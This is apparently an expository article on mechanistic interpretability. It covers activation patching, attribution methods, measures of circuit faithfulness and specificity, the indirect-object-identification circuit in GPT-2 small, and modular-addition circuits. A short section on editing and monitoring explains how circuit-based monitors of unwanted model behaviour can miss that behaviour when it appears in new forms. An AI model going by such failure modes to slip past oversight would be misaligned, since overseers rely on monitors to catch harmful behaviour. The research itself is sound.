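# Single-task circuits and shared components: do circuit boundaries hold in language models?

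## What a circuit is and what its boundary claims

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their internal parts, usually by identifying circuits. A circuit is a small portion of a network, with the connections inside it, that produces one particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. Naming a circuit means drawing a circuit boundary, which separates the parts of the network that matter for the behaviour from the rest.

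The meaning of a circuit's boundary depends on how the network was trained. Researchers sometimes train a small network from scratch on one narrow problem, and whatever a part of such a single-task network does, it does for that problem. A broadly trained model, such as a language model trained to predict general text, uses the same parts to do sums, answer exam questions and keep track of names. A researcher who finds a circuit for addition in such a model has found parts that addition uses, but those parts may or may not be specific to addition.

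### The network as a graph

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1 and described a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They used "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations that represents some property of the image, such as a curve at a certain angle.

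Language models use another architecture, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that makes circuits easy to define. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, so a prediction late in a sentence can depend on a name near its start. The MLP block works on each position separately, through a wide row of neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a logit, an unnormalised score, for every possible next token.

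Because the parts only add to the stream, its content at any depth equals the original vector plus the outputs of every part below. Heads in the same layer also add their outputs separately. The standard description stacks their results and multiplies the stack by a single matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum with one term per head. The model's computational graph therefore has a node for every head and every MLP block, and an edge from each node to every later one, since any later part can read what an earlier part wrote. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads that much of this research uses.

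A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper also makes it possible to run a circuit, by defining the circuit's output as the model's output after every node outside the circuit has been knocked out.

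A circuit's nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks, or smaller units such as individual MLP neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models of up to four billion parameters and counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks per model, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The same behaviour can therefore have one boundary among hundreds of heads and blocks and another among hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the two boundaries need not enclose the same parts of the model.

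### How researchers find the parts

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which one runs the model on one input, saves an internal activation, and pastes it into a run on a different input. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, a patching experiment needs a clean input on which the behaviour occurs, a corrupted input on which it does not, a site inside the model, and a number that measures the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". One saves the output of a single MLP block from the Louvre run, substitutes it for that block's output in the Colosseum run, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then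 repeats this for the next block.

What a patch shows depends on its direction. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, or denoising, shows which parts are enough to restore it. Suppose parts A and B both feed part C. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising them one at a time misses both. Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like the first case, and a head with a backup behaves like the second.

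Denoising can also miss early parts of a circuit, because a late part's clean value already includes the effects of every clean part before it. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring one late neuron restores the answer without revealing the earlier head that supplied "Nobel".

A patch can only detect parts that treat the two inputs differently. Corrupting the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would reveal the parts that hold the prompt's language, while corrupting it with the Louvre prompt misses them. Every circuit found this way therefore depends on the chosen contrast and the prompts tested. Cruder forms of ablation need no contrast. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is arbitrary and later parts may depend on a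 typical value. Averaging over sentences with random names also keeps the information that is constant (that a head outputs a name) and removes what varies (which name).

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time takes as many runs of the model, and larger models have far more edges. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. In edge attribution patching (EAP), which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, the estimate for an edge is the change in the sender's output between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the loss at the receiver. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover the whole graph. The weakness is that the gradient comes from the clean input alone. Suppose the model is so sure of the right answer there that small changes leave the loss flat. The slope is then near zero, and so is the edge's score, though swapping in the corrupted value outright would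 ruin the answer. The variant that Hanna and colleagues proposed, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points between the two inputs:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)),  for k = 1 to m

Here u is the sending node and v is the receiving node. The outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs are zᵤ and z′ᵤ, and s and s′ are those inputs as token embeddings. L is the loss, usually the task's metric with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to v's input. The number of steps is m, and five were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits of the same size, although circuits from real patching sometimes did better than both. Relevance patching (RelP), the other attribution method that Li and Subramani use, keeps the same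 product but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total score as it passes back through the layers.

These methods only rank components, so the researcher still has to choose a cutoff to set the circuit's boundary. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, took the smallest number of top-scoring edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. Li and Subramani took the top few per cent of nodes for each input, then kept those that recur in at least a set share of inputs, often half. In practice, recovery climbs quickly with the first edges but reaches 100% only after a long tail of minor ones, so the ranking has no obvious cutoff.

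### Three claims and their measures

Someone who draws a circuit boundary may be claiming that the parts inside are enough for the task (sufficiency), that they belong to this task more than to others (specificity), or that the same parts perform the task on every input (consistency). Papers on circuits have mostly tested whether the parts inside are sufficient and whether they are necessary, and Li and Subramani proposed adding specificity and consistency. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates the need for these additions. It counts as strong evidence for a circuit that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples, but none of these tests involves a second task.

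**Sufficiency.** The usual measure is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the task's metric, for instance the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The value m(model) comes from running the whole model on the clean input. For m(empty), every edge carries its corrupted value, and for m(circuit), only the edges outside the circuit do. If the model scores 4, the fully corrupted model 0 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 0.85. A value under 1 means the circuit lacks edges that help, and a value over 1 means it lacks edges that work against the right answer.

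The whole model, treated as a circuit, has a faithfulness score of exactly 1 on every task, so faithfulness means little without a limit on circuit size. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is the only route to the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own but accounts for only half of what the model does. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of nodes from the circuit and from the model, for many such sets, and checks that the two still behave alike. In the example, removing all of one circuit's nodes leaves that circuit empty while the model still works, so the circuit fails the test.

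**Specificity.** Researchers compare two tasks' circuits in several ways. Overlap counts shared parts:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. A difference in size lowers the score, so a circuit of 10 edges wholly inside a circuit of 100 scores only 0.1.

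Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit can do another task's work. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, write it, in effect, as

F(A, B) = (m(circuit B) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),  with every m scored on task A

and average the ratio over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Only the list of edges travels from B to A; the activations all come from task A's own prompts. The result can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and when the clean and corrupted scores lie close together the small denominator can inflate it, so the raw scores need a look too. For circuits of a fixed size Kisako and colleagues also divide by F(A, A), because a circuit seldom reproduces even its own task in full.

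The specificity gap, from Li and Subramani, approaches the matter from the side of damage. Write Δ(A, B) for the accuracy that the model loses on task A when one ablates B's circuit. Then

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − the mean of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

in percentage points. A gap near zero means that ablating A's own circuit hurts A no more than ablating some other task's circuit does.

A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose task A's circuit consists of components 1 to 5 and task B's of components 3 to 7. They share three of seven components, an overlap of about 0.43. Suppose also that the intact model answers 90% of task A's questions correctly. Ablating A's circuit lowers this to 50%, a loss of 40 points, and ablating B's circuit lowers it to 52%, a loss of 38. With B as the only other task, the gap is 2 points. Now suppose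 that ablating five random components from the rest of the model, the control Li and Subramani use, lowers accuracy only to 85%. Their measure of necessity is the control's accuracy minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact accuracy, which here is (85 − 50)/90, or 0.39. That test alone would correctly show that components 1 to 5 matter a great deal for task A, but it would not justify calling them task A's components.

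The overlap would not have determined the gap. With the same 3/7, ablating B's circuit might have lowered performance on task A by only 5 points if components 1 and 2 had contributed most of that performance, and the gap would then have been 35 points. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues reached a similar view about sufficiency, that circuits can share most of their nodes with a known reference circuit and still differ in how well they reproduce the behaviour.

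**Consistency.** Here the comparison is between inputs of one task. Li and Subramani extract a circuit for each input separately, form the task circuit from the nodes that recur often enough, and compute

reuse = the mean, over inputs i, of |task circuit ∩ circuit i| / |circuit i|

If each input's circuit has ten nodes and on average nine of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 0.9. But this measure compares only the circuits' components, and circuits with different components may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates differences of structure from differences of function, and criticizes earlier comparisons for stopping at structure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests function by building several variants of one task, with the same rule but different surface features, and measuring the faithfulness of one variant's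 circuit on the others.

### Why a single-task network gets specificity for free

Training a single-task network adjusts every weight to reduce the error on one problem, so any part that contributes to the output contributes to that problem. Specificity therefore holds by construction and doesn't show that the researcher chose the circuit's boundary well. The specificity gap is undefined here because its formula averages over other tasks, and there are none. The other two claims can still be false, because a proposed circuit can leave out parts that the network needs, and the network can use different sets of parts for different inputs. Specificity also has to be tested if the task is split into subtasks and a circuit is proposed for each.

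A language model is trained only to predict the next token. Thousands of abilities improve that prediction, and the training objective does not reward keeping them in separate components. A component may matter for addition because it matters for every task. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do such general work, for instance storing knowledge or turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. Two tasks may also use the same step, as when a model copies a name in one sentence and a colour in another. Separation could still arise during training, but whether it does has to be measured. Hanna and colleagues investigated this possibility in their 2025 study because, on one influential account, the human brain keeps its language areas separate from those for reasoning.

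Superposition gives a further reason for sharing, and it requires no common step at all. It is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*,

 the test case is a tiny network that must squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is active only rarely, it stores more than two by letting their directions overlap. The price is interference, since one active feature then looks like a faint trace of others, and a nonlinear step at the output filters most of that out. The toy networks could also compute with features stored this way, including the absolute value of a number. How far the result extends to large models is uncertain, as the researchers themselves say, but neurons with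 several unrelated meanings are a familiar sight. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out what this does to a circuit diagram: if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single line between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Two tasks can therefore depend on different features inside the same head or MLP block. Both circuits will then include that component, and ablating it will hurt both tasks, even though the tasks have no step in common. Counting shared components cannot distinguish this from real reuse. Using smaller nodes helps somewhat, but a single neuron can also carry several features.

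### Editing and monitoring

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to change a model's behaviour. Some model editing methods replace one stored fact with another by changing particular weight matrices. Li and Subramani warn that if those matrices serve many tasks, the edit may also change behaviour it wasn't meant to. They think their results apply less to methods that adjust a direction in the activations and leave whole components in place. An edit can also fail to change the intended behaviour. In the model with two parallel circuits, deleting the one that researchers have found leaves the behaviour intact.

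Monitoring a circuit to detect unwanted behaviour has the same weaknesses. Components that aren't specific to that behaviour will also be active during harmless work and cause false alarms. If the model uses other components on other inputs, a monitor tuned on one set of prompts will miss the behaviour when it appears in a different form. High faithfulness on the original prompts doesn't rule out either failure.

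## Predicting a name: a two-head network and GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced indirect object identification (IOI), a task that requires predicting the right name, to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a broadly trained model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small networks only on a simplified version of the task, and a network with just two heads solved it perfectly. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complex because the model performs many other tasks. But the two networks differ in much more than the number of tasks, and the size of the gap between them depends on how one counts heads.

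### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. To get the right answer, it is enough to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

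To find the heads that carry out this rule, the researchers worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, it changes a head's output only along one route, such as directly to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement values came from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that direct those heads, and continued back towards the start of the sentence.

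In forward order, the circuit begins at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". A second, less direct route starts with previous token heads in layers 2 and 4, which copy information about each word into the position after it. The position of "went" therefore holds information about the "John" before it, and induction heads at the second "John" match on that information. Both routes record at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where.

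Four S-inhibition heads then carry this record to the last word, "to". There it enters the queries of later heads, which determine what those heads attend to. The record contains two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference was roughly

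2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name.

In the last step, three name mover heads at "to" copy earlier names by raising the logit of whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so their attention to "Mary" averages 0.59. The researchers tested the copying by passing names through each head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

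Two negative name mover heads attend to the same names but lower their logits, which Wang and colleagues thought might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The full circuit has seven classes of head (head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero):

| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy each word's identity to the next position |
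| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | find the earlier occurrence of the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | find it by way of the word that followed it |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
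| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over copying when the name movers are missing |

Many of these heads do the same job outside IOI. On sequences of random tokens repeated twice, which contain no names or grammar, the two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest duplicate token heads. Most of the name movers and their backups also helped predict the next token in these sequences. Wang and colleagues did not test whether ablating the circuit harms IOI more than other tasks, but these results make it unlikely that the early heads are specific to IOI.

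The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which run normally in every test of the circuit. Knocking out the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the others has little effect, but knocking out all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLP blocks in place.

### Backup heads and the circuit's scores

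Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another class, and describe the cutoff as arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to the subject. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), backup head 10.6 already attends to the indirect object in the intact model but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Once the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a random comparison head stays near 0.01.

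The negative heads also compensate when the name movers are removed, by pushing the answer down less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes the compensation by the backup heads and the negative heads to different mechanisms. When the name movers have already written a name, the negative heads attend to it more and suppress it, while the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and each reversal makes the right answer more likely.

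It is uncertain why a model would have such backup heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so rewards it for not relying on any one of them. They also remarked that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when studied on only a narrow slice of the training data. On that view, heads that duplicate each other on IOI sentences may do different things on other text. Compensation also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on text from the full training distribution and found that later parts made up for some of the lost effect. The repair was incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original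 effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backup heads stay inactive until the name movers fail. They gradually weakened the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by mixing each head's activation with its activation on the same sentence with the names swapped, and measured how much ten heads in layers 10 and 11 then contributed. If backup heads switch on only when the name movers fail, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. In seven of the ten heads, the contribution instead rose roughly linearly from the intact model as the signal weakened. The negative head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. Its contribution rose by about 0.89 when the name movers' signal was reduced to neutral. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads always oppose the name movers and that ablation releases this existing opposition. The evidence is modest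 because they fitted each line to only three points and checked it at two more in the same range. Other smooth curves might fit as well. Head 10.6 was not among the seven, although its direct contribution rises when all the name movers are removed.

The dispute affects where to draw the circuit's boundary. The backups contribute little while the model is intact, so a circuit that describes only the model's normal behavior could leave them out and have 18 heads. They have to be included if the circuit is meant to predict what happens after damage.

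Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. With every other head knocked out, the circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. Unlike the usual faithfulness formula, this ratio does not subtract the score of an empty circuit. The minimality test measures how much each head changes the logit difference once some of the others are gone. All 26 heads passed, but the weakest two backups changed it by only about 0.04, roughly 1% of the original. Removing the four S-inhibition heads left a logit difference of 0.24. Removing both negative heads raised the circuit's score to 4.07, above that of the whole model.

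The circuit did worse on the completeness test. It stayed close to the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, from both. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap between the two, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes in ways the researchers could not interpret. The circuit therefore lacks something the model can use, although it reproduces the model's normal behaviour well.

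High faithfulness doesn't require all 26 heads either. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one failed the completeness test even when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. The 87% also depends on the method. Their diagram specifies connections between heads, but their test knocks out whole heads, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score is highly sensitive to such choices. The hand-found circuit is still a useful reference. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), Hsu, Zhou and colleagues found it more faithful than circuits of the same size from two automatic methods.

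### A network with two heads

Adhikari reduced the task to sequences of five symbols: a start marker, three names and a closing marker. After the closing marker, the network has to predict the name that occurred only once, so the answer to "John, Mary, John" is "Mary". Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be the one that repeats, which makes 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so perfect accuracy shows that a network can represent the rule for these sequences, but not that it would apply the rule to new ones. The networks had no MLP blocks or layer normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions, which the heads of a layer divided between them. A one-layer network therefore had the same number of parameters with one head as with two.

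With no attention layer, the network gave each name a probability of 1/6. With one head, it gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 1/2, because the closing marker attended about equally to both and attending to a name raised that name's logit. Adding a second head brought accuracy to 100%.

Adhikari examined what each of the two heads wrote at the closing marker. One wrote approximately the sum of the two names' directions (correct + incorrect), and the other approximately their difference (correct − incorrect). Suppose that, after "John, Mary, John", the sum head adds 3 to the logits of both John and Mary, while the difference head adds 3 to Mary's and subtracts 3 from John's:

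Mary: 3 + 3 = 6
John: 3 − 3 = 0

The four names that do not appear also have 0, so Mary gets a probability of about 99%. The sum head alone would give John and Mary about 45% each, much like the one-head network. The difference head alone would already put Mary first, at about 83%, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why a single head fails. Adhikari's explanation, inferred from the trained network but not proved, is that one head cannot both work out which name is right and copy it to the output. The two heads' roles are also less separate than in the example, because the difference head writes partly in the sum direction.

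The sum head attends to the first two names by position, and its pattern hardly changed when Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding. The difference head attends mainly to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. In GPT-2, duplicate token heads flag the repeated name, but no earlier layer does so here, so the closing marker's raw attention score for a name depends only on that name and its position. The softmax normalizes these scores together, so the third name still affects how much weight the first two receive. Position helps, but a network trained without position embeddings reached about 70% accuracy, and its two heads behaved alike.

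Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, which solved the task differently. In the first layer, the third name's position gathers information that depends on the order of the names, and the second layer's head moves that information to the closing marker. To see how the second head used the first, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the second head's queries, keys or values in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries (all 60 sequences), 93% for values (56) and 27% for keys (16). Adhikari's abstract describes the connection as running mainly through queries and keys, but these numbers suggest queries and values. Picking one of the two names at random would get half the answers right, so a fall of 100% means the subtraction must have pushed the second head towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

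### Does the number of tasks explain the difference?

Adhikari suggests that multi-task pressure makes circuits in broadly trained models "overly complex", and that training on one task reveals simpler ones. GPT-2 small offers some support. Its IOI circuit uses induction heads and previous token heads that also work on random tokens, as we would expect if training had built the circuit from parts that were useful for other tasks. Wang and colleagues also remark that parts can look redundant on a narrow slice of the data, which fits Adhikari's suggestion.

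The networks differ in several other ways that could produce a larger circuit. Adhikari's network receives three names in fixed places, while GPT-2 small has to find names at varying distances in ordinary sentences, with many possible names and a large vocabulary of other words. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) even finds small differences between the circuits for "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". GPT-2 small is also much deeper, and its MLP blocks take part in the task. Adhikari acknowledges not knowing how complicated the sentences would have to become before two heads were no longer enough.

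Depth alone changes how a network performs IOI. The one-layer network added two outputs together, while Adhikari's two-layer network, which performed only IOI, passed information from one layer to the next, as GPT-2 small does. At least part of GPT-2 small's step-by-step structure could therefore come from having many layers.

Circuits also vary in size between networks that do the same number of tasks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to decide whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They then compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. At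 the last word of an IOI sentence, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a sentence in which the other name repeats, and counted a success if the model switched to the other answer. At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five models needed two. At 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three.

The same test narrows the gap in head count between Adhikari's network and GPT-2 small. In the worked example, the sum head writes the same output after "John, Mary, John" and "John, Mary, Mary", and only the difference head's output changes. Swapping that output would switch the answer, so the test would count one head in the idealised two-head network, against two or three in models the size of GPT-2 small. The test ignores the heads that detect the repeated name and steer the name movers, and these make up much of GPT-2 small's circuit.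 But a count of two against 26 is no fairer, because it compares every head in one network with a selection from the other that includes backup heads, which take over when others are damaged.

The two-head network shows that the rule needs very few components when the names are in fixed positions. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains a two-head version of the rule among its heads, or that GPT-2 small's additional heads come from its other tasks, because neither Adhikari nor Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks. Testing this would require keeping the architecture and the 60 sequences fixed, adding other tasks to the training, and checking whether the sum head and the difference head keep their roles.

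## Addition: small trained networks and language models

Addition allows a closer comparison than name prediction because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks add, and others have since looked for the same computation in language models. Both kinds of network represent numbers as points on circles. The small networks add almost entirely by rotating those circles. Language models spread addition over thousands of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether those neurons carry out one algorithm or many separate rules.

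### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus P. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. Here P was 113, which gives 12,769 possible input pairs. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

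The network's solution treats each number as an angle. Let w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k is the frequency. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, maps a to the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention heads and MLP neurons then combine these values to find the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

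Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step for the remainder, because an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn.

Take a modulus of 7 and the sum 5 + 4, whose answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51°) from the next. The number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43), so the formulas give

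(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2 on the circle. The candidate 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 still score 0.62. Other frequencies arrange the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers come close:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
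| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Summing over the three frequencies leaves every wrong answer 3.5 below the right one. Summing matters more in a network with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency separates the right answer from the closest wrong one by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the same imprecision to explain why the network adds on several circles at once.

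The trained network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations that hold the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. These tests are strong evidence that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary.

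Nanda and colleagues describe a single circuit for modular addition, but it has internal divisions. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each mostly follow one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency write only that frequency's sine and cosine to the logits. The network therefore runs the same calculation in parallel for five frequencies, and a researcher could reasonably draw one boundary around all five copies or a separate boundary around each.

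The mechanism also changed during training. The network first memorised its training sums. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built the trigonometric circuit while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat, so for thousands of epochs it contained two mechanisms for its only task. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) then removed the memorised solution.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the trigonometric algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and trained networks on addition modulo 59 to see how often it appears. Some of the networks instead used a method the researchers called the Pizza, which averages the two points rather than multiplying their coordinates.

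The average of two points on a circle lies on the line through the centre at the angle halfway between them, w(a+b)/2. The MLP then has to double this angle. It can do so with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for a candidate becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which shrinks as the inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other. At frequency 2, the factor is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3, so the second circle makes up for the small factor that 6 + 3 has on the first.

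Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with attention weights fixed at a constant, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits from each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock and had 100% accuracy with three circles.

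The Clock has to multiply its two inputs, and attention makes that possible. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from constant to ordinary, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

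A network trained on a single task can therefore learn any of several mechanisms, depending on its architecture and starting weights, so a diagram of one network's circuit may not describe another's.

### An algorithm that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue.

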